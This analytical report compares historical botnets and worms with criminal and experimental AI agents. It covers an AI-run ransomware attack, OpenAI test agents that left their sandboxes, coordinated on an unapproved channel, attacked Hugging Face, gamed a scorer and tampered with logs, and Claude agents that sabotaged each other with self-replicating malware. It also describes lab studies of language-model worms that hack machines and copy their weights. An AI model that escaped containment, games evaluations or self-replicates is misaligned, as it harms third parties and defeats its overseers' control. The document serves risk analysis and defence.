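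A criminal can collect a ransom without being able to restore the victim's files, as long as the victim believes he can. But a cautious victim will ask for proof, and later victims stop paying once they hear that paying doesn't recover the files, as happened with WannaCry. Unrecoverable files were acceptable to NotPetya's operators because they wanted destruction, whereas JadePuffer was apparently after money. If the model had made up the bitcoin address, any payment would have gone to a stranger.

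Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thinks the operator was an amateur who let the model encrypt a system without making sure he would have the keys. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Walton as also saying that the operator failed to provide his own bitcoin address. Sysdig's evidence neither confirms nor rules out the claim about the address.

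JadePuffer's next attack suggests that losing the key was a mistake. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the operator returned to the same Langflow server in July with a purpose-built encryption program called ENCFORGE. The ransom note gave the same email address as before. ENCFORGE encrypts files with a random key, then locks that key with a public key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key, presumably JadePuffer, can unlock it. The new note also gave no bitcoin address and told victims to email for payment instructions.

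These changes fixed both weaknesses of the June attack. JadePuffer may have learned of the weaknesses from Sysdig's report, or may already have been working on ENCFORGE. Either way, he seems to have wanted to be able to sell victims their data back.

ENCFORGE also gave JadePuffer more control over the damage, because it encrypts files only when explicitly told to and otherwise does a trial run. The agent still handled the break-in. When it could not download ENCFORGE the normal way, it wrote a series of scripts in under six minutes to get the program out of an isolated part of the server and run it on the main system. JadePuffer left the encryption, where a mistake could cost him the ransom, to a fixed program instead of code the agent wrote during the attack.

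In the June attack, JadePuffer therefore lost control of the damage. The agent followed a harmful order but made a serious mistake while doing so. It may have deleted the databases through another mistake or because it was ordered to, and nobody can tell which without seeing its instructions. There is no sign that JadePuffer lost any of the other four kinds of control. The agent attacked the chosen victim, and Sysdig did not report that the agent copied itself to other machines.

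### Later criminal cases

The security firm ZeroFox also considered agents unreliable for extortion, writing in its assessment of the JadePuffer case that agents' code was likely to produce ransom demands that did not work. It had not yet seen ready-made kits for such attacks on sale, and it expected the next case to come from an unknown or little-regarded group rather than one of the ten leading gangs.

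An attack on a group of British schools in September shows more clearly how criminals combine agents with their own work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* attributes it to an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang, meaning a criminal who carries out attacks with the gang's software. Bitdefender, the security firm Baciu works for, had not investigated an attack of this kind before.

On 13 September, the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it after another 49 seconds, and rewrote it for a different tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine such retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds however much the attacker changed, although a person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change. The attacker took several minutes to move to a new task. Baciu thinks a person probably chose the tasks while a model handled the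 retries.

The attacker also tried to reach the schools' backup software through the wrong port and with a login method that did not match the manual. Models often make such mistakes when they write from memory, but so do people. Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer and accepts that someone may have copied commands and results between the victim's network and a chatbot. In that case, a person would have approved every step, and the model would not have been acting as an agent.

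The attacker linked the schools' separate networks so that accounts from one could log in to another, then used those links to reach more schools. This looks deliberate, so there is no sign that he lost control. If an agent did part of the work, it was following a harmful instruction.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, reported on 17 September that an AI agent had attacked a company in Spain, scanning it for weaknesses and then accessing files and data. An investigation was still under way. Until investigators establish who ran the agent and what its instructions were, we cannot tell whether anyone lost control of it.

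### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a program scored their results. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, and the break-in was not part of the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents averaged nearly 60 messages each.

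The Decoder reported that OpenAI first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigation instead found that the agents apparently wanted to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) helps explain why. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated results, partly by trying to tamper with logs. At that point, they needed to know what the scorer would accept more than they needed the correct answers.

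This account is better supported than OpenAI's first one because the investigators studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning in detail. Their records were still unreliable, however, as 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained faked material, according to noze.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The investigators spent six days in total at its offices and mainly studied 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. OpenAI could remove information from their report, but according to the statement reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the cases the report points out.

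OpenAI lost control of the damage, because its agents attacked another company's systems during a test that was meant to stay in sandboxes. It also lost some control of command, because the agents coordinated with each other through a channel it had not approved. The agents' activity crossed the sandbox boundaries, but the published figures do not describe copies of the agents spreading to other people's machines, as a worm would. There is also no suggestion that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents once it decided to.

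The agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to, and the attack was too long and organized to be a simple mistake. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability to solve the test's tasks, but the agents worked on getting the scorer to record success.

Sophos describes a different incident that was closer to a mistake about the boundaries of a test. During an Anthropic test, a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI, the real public registry for Python software, as part of an attack on a fictional target.

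### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

The agents at OpenAI cooperated, but Anthropic has also studied agents that get in each other's way. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each run used three copies of the same Claude model, working on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). All three had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, each into a different language. At first, none knew about the others.

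Anthropic did 120 runs with every model and watched each run for four hours. The agents soon noticed that someone was undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of what they used as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

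Mirai also removed competing programs from the devices it infected, but its creators had programmed it to. Nobody had told the Claude agents to attack anyone. They came up with the sabotage themselves as a way to finish ordinary programming work. One agent running Claude Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

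More capable models were not always more peaceful. Agents running Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, and in some runs they later restored access as part of a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language made the program run fastest. In one of these runs, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their assignments.

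Anthropic says it saw the fighting consistently and with every model it tested, but it does not report how often the agents used self-replicating malware, how the malware copied itself, or how many copies it made. The figures for how the conflicts ended do not show how often agents used such malware, because agents that eventually made peace may have used it earlier in the run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can turn to sabotage without being ordered to, but it provides little evidence about how well their malware would spread on a real network.

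The design also made conflict very likely, because the three tasks could not all succeed and the agents had enough access to the shared machine to lock each other out. Anthropic based the setup on behaviour it had seen in real use, but does not say how common that behaviour is. All the agents in a run used the same model, and agents from different companies might react to each other differently.

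The researchers lost control of the damage in the sense that the agents chose harmful methods nobody had requested. In the contest that Rust won, the researchers also lost some control of command, because two agents abandoned their instructions under a deal they had made among themselves. An operator might prefer a truce to a fight, but his agent would still have stopped following his instructions. The agents' sabotage had no known effect on systems outside the experiment.

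Agents can also cause harm without hostility, while only trying to do their assigned work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that contacted it 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted only 117. The Morris worm overloaded computers in a similar way because its author had misjudged how many copies would arrive. In the experiment, each agent made much the same choice and apparently failed to allow for the combined effect. This was a harmful mistake and a loss of control over the damage.

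## Laboratory tests of worms driven by language models

Anthropic's Claude agents wrote self-replicating malware without being told to, and Anthropic did not publish figures on how well it spread. In three other studies from 2026, researchers told language models to spread from machine to machine and measured how far they spread.

### What an AI worm has to copy

WannaCry attacked every Windows computer through the same flaw, so a computer with Microsoft's patch was safe from it. Some worms carry several exploits, but their creators choose them before release. In an AI worm, a language model chooses how to attack each new machine. It examines the programs running there, picks a weakness, writes commands to exploit it and tries something else if they fail. Patching one flaw therefore protects a machine only if the model can't find another way in.

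The model can also use flaws that became public after its training ended. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Toronto test of this on three machines with flaws published that April and May. The worm could look up public descriptions of the flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Conficker's operators would have had to write an update, sign it and get it past the Working Group's domain blocks to give their worm a new exploit.

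A complete copy of an AI worm consists of the harness, the instructions and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The weights are by far the largest part. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a paper from the AI safety organization Palisade Research, used a model with 119 gigabytes of weights, about 300 million times the size of Slammer's single packet.

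A model this large needs a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which most computers lack. A copy of the worm on a weaker machine can leave out the weights and send its prompts to a model running elsewhere, but it stops working if it loses that connection.

An AI worm of this kind also needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The companies behind Claude and GPT keep their weights secret, so an agent that uses those models can copy only its harness and instructions, and the company can close the agent's account.

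### A week in a network of 33 machines

Guan's team built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which ran Linux or Windows or simulated IoT devices. Each machine had at least one weakness, such as a default password or the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. The team released the worm from an additional machine and let it run for seven days without intervening. They repeated this for a total of 15 runs, with the worm driven by an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

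On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper also says that the worm took over 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure is the percentage of machines taken over among those whose weakness the worm had identified.) Copies made further copies for about five generations in an average run, and for seven in the two longest.

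Individual attacks succeeded 44 per cent of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by having different copies attack the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, five attempts per machine would have taken 94 per cent of the network. The worm took only 70 per cent in a week, so some machines must have been much harder for it to infect than others.

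The worm was also slow, taking days to infect about 20 machines, whereas Slammer reached most of its 75,000 victims in ten minutes. Guan and colleagues found that the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, instead of doubling at regular intervals as in the growth equation. The network of 33 machines may have been too small for doubling to show.

### Running on stolen graphics processors

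The Toronto researchers designed their worm to run on its victims' hardware. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it was supposed to install its language model there, and copies on weaker machines could then use that model. The operator would pay nothing for each new infection, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

The main experiment did not test whether the worm could run its language model on stolen GPUs. Five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, but the team owned only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy of the worm sent its prompts to a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster than it would have with a single stolen GPU.

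In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts. This makes a worm that runs entirely on captured GPUs plausible. But the main runs did not show a worm surviving that way for a week, although the paper's term "self-sustaining" suggests they did.

### How the researchers contained their worm

On several occasions, the worm rewrote its own program without instructions to do so after an attack or a copying attempt had failed. Mirai's creators lost control of their source code when other people obtained it, but a worm that edits itself can produce variants without anyone else's involvement.

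The worm might remove any safeguard inside an infected machine, so the researchers put the limits on the computers that hosted the virtual machines, where the worm had no access. One layer blocked traffic leaving the test network, and another supplied stored software packages so that the worm seemed to have internet access. A third cut off the remaining routes out of the laboratory's servers. A final check kept the worm from running anywhere else if somebody started it by accident.

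The researchers did not trust the worm's logs, so they used separate programs to check which machines were running a copy. They gave the worm no means of hiding, kept its code private and informed the Canadian government before publishing. All of these limits depended on the researchers owning every machine that the worm could reach.

### Getting the model to run on the victim

Palisade focused on the step that the main Toronto runs had left out. In each basic test, an agent had to break into one server, copy a model to it and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered questions.

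The table shows the results against the first target. Some models refused the task in many runs, and the success rates exclude those runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
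| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are open-weight and copied their own weights. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their rates measure how well they can set up another company's model on a machine they have broken into.

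The smallest Qwen model succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and the largest in 9 of 47, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also used different harnesses. If refusals count as failures, the largest model's success rate drops to 7 per cent. Such refusals would hardly protect anyone from a determined criminal, because people can remove the safety training from an open-weight model.

Breaking in was easier for the models than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.5 in all 37, but together they produced only eight working copies. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often and produced 29. Over nine months, the models improved almost entirely at moving the weights and getting the model to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks.

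### Copies that make further copies

A worm's copies must be able to repeat the attack. To test this, Palisade saved the state of a server on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then launched an attack from that saved state on a second server with a different weakness. It then repeated the process for a third step.

The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6 per cent at the third (6 of 94), again without refusals. The agent took full control more often at the later steps, in 94 and 96 per cent of runs compared with 64 per cent at the first. But once in control, it produced a working copy 30 per cent of the time at the first step and only 9 and 7 per cent at the next two. Runs that failed after taking control had usually run out of time or out of room in the model's working memory. The targets also differed from step to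 step, so it is hard to say whether the copies were weaker.

A worm grows only if each copy makes more than one other before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6 per cent, a copy would need about 16 attempts to make one more. Palisade measured 30 to 60 minutes for a successful replication, so 16 consecutive attempts might take half a day or more. Each attempt would also need another vulnerable server with a suitable GPU. Opus 4.6 would need only two attempts, but its copies would be Qwen models, which would replicate at Qwen's success rate.

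*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also describes a chain of copies across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the first machine and did not intervene again. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model and its copies broke into the other three machines one after another, using a different weakness each time, and installed a new copy on each. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

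This is the clearest demonstration so far of a model spreading itself over several steps, but it is only one chain. If each step had the 33 per cent success rate from the basic test, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. The result may have been luck, or the model may do better on ordinary rented machines.

### Cheap devices without a graphics processor

Most of the devices in the Mirai and Kimwolf botnets could not run any of these models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at what smaller models could do on such hardware.

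The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one). That is about 34,000 tokens, or 25,000 English words, a day. The researchers had set up the boxes themselves, so the test showed only that such devices can run the model.

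In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), the hardware ranged from a small circuit board to a Mac and a PC with a gaming GPU.

Small models failed when they had to carry out the whole sequence of finding a device, getting control of it, setting up the model and moving on to the next. 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, describes the test, which used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, got a model running on all eight in four of five trials. Three smaller models, including the one from the TV boxes, did not get one running on any. Zhou and Freeman write that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. For example,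 a model that gets each of four steps right 80 per cent of the time will complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout this test and installed Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the devices instead of copying itself. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) rightly say that this is not self-replication. The spread depended on that one server, just as Mirai's growth depended on its loader, and would have stopped if defenders had shut the server down. The Anthropic researchers themselves wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

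### The forecast for the end of 2026

No model small enough to run on a TV box can yet complete the process, but Zhou and Freeman expect that to change soon. Small models have gained about 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index of general ability, and at that rate they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Worms that carry a small model's weights might become possible soon afterwards.

The forecast assumes that a model with GLM-5.2's general ability will be as good at this task, which may not be true. Palisade's results suggest that small models are improving quickly. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of the target server in 9 of 25 runs, and its successor of the same size did so in 25 of 31. The smallest model Palisade tested, with 27 billion parameters, could already copy itself to a server with a suitable GPU a third of the time. Cheap devices with little memory and no standard software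 may be the harder problem.

Models small enough to run comfortably on a single cheap device are still unreliable at far simpler jobs. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial of a much smaller model than those Anthropic tested.

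Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm on cheap devices would take days to double, while Mirai at first took 75 minutes. If the worm doubled every three days, 15 infected boxes could grow to 1.8 million devices, the estimated size of Kimwolf, in about seven weeks, provided there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody cleaned any.

If the worm's infections doubled every three days without any cleaning, b in the growth equation would be about 0.23 a day. The worm would then die out if owners removed the average infection within 4.3 days, compared with about 12 seconds for Slammer. But Conficker infections lasted about 100 days on average in 2009, and few people check their TV box for malware. Internet providers and device makers would have time to act against a slow worm if they noticed it.

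### Whether the weights are too large to spread

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider the size of language models the biggest practical obstacle to self-replication. One of them, Watkins, said that replicating a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network", and that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

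None of the three studies contradicts Watkins about the most powerful models. For smaller models, size is less of an obstacle than it seems. Sending Palisade's 119 gigabytes of weights would take about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common between servers, but more than five hours from a home connection that uploads at 50 megabits per second. Some of the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the infected machine, although nobody had suggested it. In the Toronto design, only machines with GPUs need the weights.

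The shortage of suitable machines is a more serious limit. Palisade's researchers write that few servers on the internet have the right GPUs, and that finding such servers that a model can also break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their agents did not have to search for a target because the instructions specified it.

A shortage of GPUs would also make the Toronto worm easier to stop. Guan and colleagues say it has no single point of failure because copies that lose one model can switch to another, but this works only while they can reach another model. If a thousand infected cameras depended on two stolen GPUs, defenders could disable them all by finding and shutting down two machines, much as they have disabled botnets by seizing command servers.

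### Whether defenders would notice

Watkins and others also expect such large transfers to look suspicious on a monitored company network. Palisade accepts that a spreading agent leaves signs, such as large file transfers, scanning and unusual GPU use, but notes that the agents moved files in several different ways and that AI companies routinely copy models between servers. It compares the 30 to 60 minutes each copy takes with the median of 10 days before companies detect an intruder.

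The comparison with 10 days is weak because that figure covers ordinary intruders, many of whom try to stay hidden, and a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes may be easier to spot. None of the studies measured how long a watchful defender would take to notice an attack. The Toronto worm made no attempt to hide, and the machines it attacked had no software to raise an alarm or stop it.

Being visible on the network matters less in homes, where usually nobody is watching. Mirai's bots scanned so slowly that owners rarely noticed them, and a model producing less than one token a second would need little bandwidth for its commands. But dividing the model among many devices creates constant traffic between them, and if the devices were in different homes, their internet providers could see it.

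### Whether the targets were too easy

All three teams made the break-in easier than usual. The Toronto network had a weakness on every machine and no antivirus software or active firewall. Each of Palisade's servers had a single simple flaw and stored its login details where an intruder could find them. The Anthropic researchers left their simulated devices accessible without a password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the Anthropic researchers had removed some security steps.

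These choices probably inflate the results a great deal. In the Toronto tests, the worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts, or about 2.3 attempts for each machine it took over. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness and the model could not tell which, the worm would need about 23 attempts. It would spread roughly ten times more slowly, and defenders would have far more chances to notice a failed attack.

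The weaknesses were realistic. Guan and colleagues took theirs from lists of flaws that attackers exploit and lists of common errors in web software, and default passwords were enough for Mirai to spread. The open entrance that makes the Anthropic test look easy is also realistic for TV boxes, because Kimwolf spread through the same one. However, the test's results don't apply to devices that require a password.

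### No known case outside the laboratory

No publicly known worm carries a language model's weights from one victim to the next. JadePuffer's agent, for example, attacked a target that a person had chosen. Watkins thinks criminals using agents to speed up their usual attacks are the more realistic concern for now, and the criminal cases of 2026 support this view.

Laboratory studies can't answer this objection, but the lack of cases is weak evidence that such worms are impossible, because the models have only recently become good enough. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. They concluded that none posed a credible threat yet, though the models succeeded at many parts of self-replication and were improving fast. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are newer than those five.

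Criminals may also see little reason to use such a worm. A conventional bot like Mirai is small and fast and runs on a cheap camera, and Kimwolf, also a conventional program, has infected more than a million devices. An AI worm would be most useful to someone who wants to spread through a varied company network, where a worm with a fixed set of exploits soon runs out of machines it can infect.

### Copying without being told to

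In all these tests, the researchers instructed the agents to spread or to install a model on other machines. The results therefore show what the agents can do when asked, not how often an agent would copy itself during some other task.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews earlier work on both hacking and self-replication. Pan and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could replicate itself in 70 per cent of trials when it already had access to the target machine. This figure measures the model's ability to copy itself and does not cover breaking into the machine.

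The evidence is mixed on whether models tend to copy themselves without being told to. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to do so when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a cluster of servers. Copying a program to more servers is a normal response to such pressure, so the models may have been trying to do their assigned job. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, but the success rate of models told to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

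Anthropic's Claude agents used self-replicating malware to win a dispute over a shared machine, which also fits the idea that models copy programs because it helps with an assigned task. A criminal releasing an AI worm would not depend on this tendency, because he would order the worm to spread. The tendency matters more to a criminal who gives an agent a different job and wants it to stay on one victim's network.

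## What carries over from botnets to criminals' AI agents

No criminal is known to have released an AI worm, so the best guide to what would happen if one did is the experience of earlier malware operators. The table compares the main cases. "Kept" means only that there is no sign the operators lost control, and "given up" means that they deliberately handed it over. Some entries are judgements based on little evidence, especially where nobody has identified the operators.

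| Case | Spread | Command | Source code | Damage | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Lost | Never had it | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Conficker, 2008 | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Unclear | Lost |
| Mirai after its release, 2016 | Given up | Kept for own bots | Given up | Given up | Given up |
| Kaye's Mirai botnet, 2016 | Kept | Kept | Already public | Lost | Kept |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Lost | Unclear | Kept | Lost | Lost |
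| NotPetya, 2017 | Partly lost | Kept | Kept | Partly lost | Lost |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Lost | Unclear | Partly lost | Partly lost | Lost |
| TeamPCP's versions, 2026 | Given up | Kept | Given up | Unclear | Given up |
| JadePuffer's first attack, 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Kept | Partly lost | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Operators lost or gave up the ability to stop their malware whenever each copy could infect the next machine without using the operators' servers. A working command channel did not prevent this. NotPetya's operators could send orders to individual machines, and Conficker's operators could still reach machines running version C while older versions spread without them. Kaye kept more control because Mirai bots needed their operator's servers to infect a device.

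Keeping the source code secret did not help much either. The operators of Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all did so and still could not stop their worms. But publishing the code was enough to lose nearly every other kind of control, as Jha and his partners found. Unusually, the WannaCry operators' loss of control over stopping their worm spared many victims, because a stranger ended the outbreak within hours.

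Unlike the worms, neither set of AI agents spread copies of itself to other people's machines. In both AI cases, the operator lost control of the damage, and OpenAI also lost some control of command. So far, then, AI agents have resembled worms mainly in their operators' loss of control over the damage.

The table also can't show how often operators lose control. These cases are well known because something went wrong, and a criminal who ran a small botnet for a year and then switched it off would have left few traces.

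### The argument from botnets to agents

The case for expecting criminals to lose control of AI agents rests on four premises:

1. Many people with little skill will run agents for crime.
2. Nobody can recall an agent's code once other people or machines have copies.
3. Damage to others costs the operator little.
4. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, so its operator can't check them beforehand.

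It follows that some criminals who run agents without containment will lose control of them. "Some" is a low bar. If 1,000 people each ran an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting out of control, the chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the operators' mistakes are independent. The kind of control the operators would lose matters more, because an agent that wipes one company's database does far less harm than a worm nobody can stop.

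### How well the cases support it

Whenever a working tool has been free, low-skilled operators have quickly started using it. Strangers were running Mirai botnets within days of its release, and the analyst quoted by Scholes thought JadePuffer was an amateur. Free harnesses for AI agents already exist too. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes OpenClaw, which had become the most popular software project on GitHub. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To replicate, an agent only has to copy these files to a new server, install OpenClaw there and start it. According to the post, this is easy for current models. One developer mentioned in the post wants to release self-replicating agents because he likes the idea.

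An AI worm takes more skill to build. Researchers from four institutions worked on the harness, which Guan and colleagues think mattered more than their model. It divides each attack into eight phases, splits every decision among several calls to the model, and includes ready-made tools for installing a new copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. The team kept the tools and much of the design private so that criminals could not reuse them. An amateur would struggle to build such a harness, but Jha's imitators had not built Mirai either, and one leak of a working harness could give amateurs the same capability.

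The best-supported premise is that released code is hard to recall. Nobody got back Mirai, Zeus, the LockBit builder or the NSA's exploits. But a running agent needs more than its code. If it depends on a company's model or a rented server, someone can cut it off without recovering any copies, much as npm stopped Shai-Hulud by removing packages from the registry. The difficulty of recall therefore matters most for a worm that carries its own model weights.

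The evidence on whether attackers care about damage to others is more mixed. The attackers of Dyn carried on after the outage was in the news, and the GRU probably accepted some damage abroad. But WannaCry's operators earned little once people heard that paying did not recover files, Kaye's router outage attracted the police, and Kimwolf's attacks spoiled the proxy service its operator was selling. Criminals evidently care about damage that costs them money or attracts attention, though they tended to discover this after causing it.

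An operator who pays for every call to a model will notice a growing bill if his AI agent runs out of control, and the agent stops when he stops paying. The operator of an AI worm running on stolen GPUs would get no bill to warn him and couldn't stop the worm by withholding payment.

AI agents can choose their behaviour while running. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, Anthropic's Claude agents sabotaged each other, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own program. But Morris's fixed code surprised him too, so an operator can lose control even of software that makes no such choices. The agents' choices were not always harmful. JadePuffer's agent stayed with its chosen victim, and many of the Claude agents removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

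*Personality self-replicators* adds an evolutionary argument that if agents copy and alter their own files, the versions that spread best will become more common, even though nobody designed them to. For example, if an edit happened to delete an operator's limit on copying, the resulting agents would soon outnumber the limited ones. This is plausible in principle, but Mirai gives it little support, because improvements to the code did not explain which early botnets grew.

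### Whether the old remedies would work

How easily defenders can stop an agent depends mostly on where its model runs. An agent that uses a company's model service must send the company a request before each step. An agent can also run an open-weight model on rented servers, so no AI company sees its requests, but someone has to provide the servers. An AI worm that carries its own weights runs on its victims' hardware.

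| What has limited botnets | Agent using a model service | Agent on rented machines | AI worm with its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | No | No | Only copies not saved to disk |
| Rivals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Patches | Protect victims | Protect victims | Slow the spread |
| Seized command servers | Yes, if the AI company cuts off access | Yes, if the host cuts off access | Only if copies share a few models |
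| Sinkholes | Little use | Little use | Only if copies contact a known address |
| Arrests | Usually, once payment ends | Usually, once the rent runs out | No |

Newer Mirai variants survive restarts, and an AI worm could too by saving its files to disk. Even if restarting a machine removed the worm, Guan and colleagues expect surviving copies to reinfect that machine.

Mirai's imitators kept each other's botnets small by fighting over the same devices. Rival AI worms would compete for an even scarcer resource, since a GPU often has room for only one large model. But they might reach an agreement instead, as the Claude Mythos 5 agents nearly always did.

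Experts disagree about how well patching protects against AI worms. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology argues that an AI worm will find another hole when someone closes the first. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, replies that prompt patching, strong passwords and a second login step still protect a machine. Hutchins is right when the owner has fixed every weakness, but a machine with several is still exposed in the way Vazdar describes. A single patch lowers N in the growth equation much less against an AI worm than it did against WannaCry, so owners have to do more work for the same protection.

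An AI company that closes an agent's account can achieve more than police who seize a command server. Mirai bots kept scanning after losing their server, but an agent cannot act without a model. However, the operator can switch to another company, or the agent can split a suspicious task into requests that each look harmless. The agent could also use stolen access keys, which JadePuffer's agent was already searching for. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use such keys, but they expect a future worm could.

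Rent is a crude kill switch for an agent running on rented machines. If police arrest the operator, his agent should stop when nobody pays the next bill. It might survive by moving to free hosting or earning money, and people are already experimenting with agents that take small jobs or issue cryptocurrency tokens. *Personality self-replicators* reports that many of these attempts fail. In tests from 2025, Black and colleagues found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and maintain access. Models have improved since, so this weakness may already have shrunk.

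A hosting company may also refuse to act. Coelho had to complain to five companies before one shut down Mirai's command server, and some agents may have no ordinary hosting company to complain to. The Moltbunker project advertises a network on which agents could run and copy themselves without a central company in charge. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

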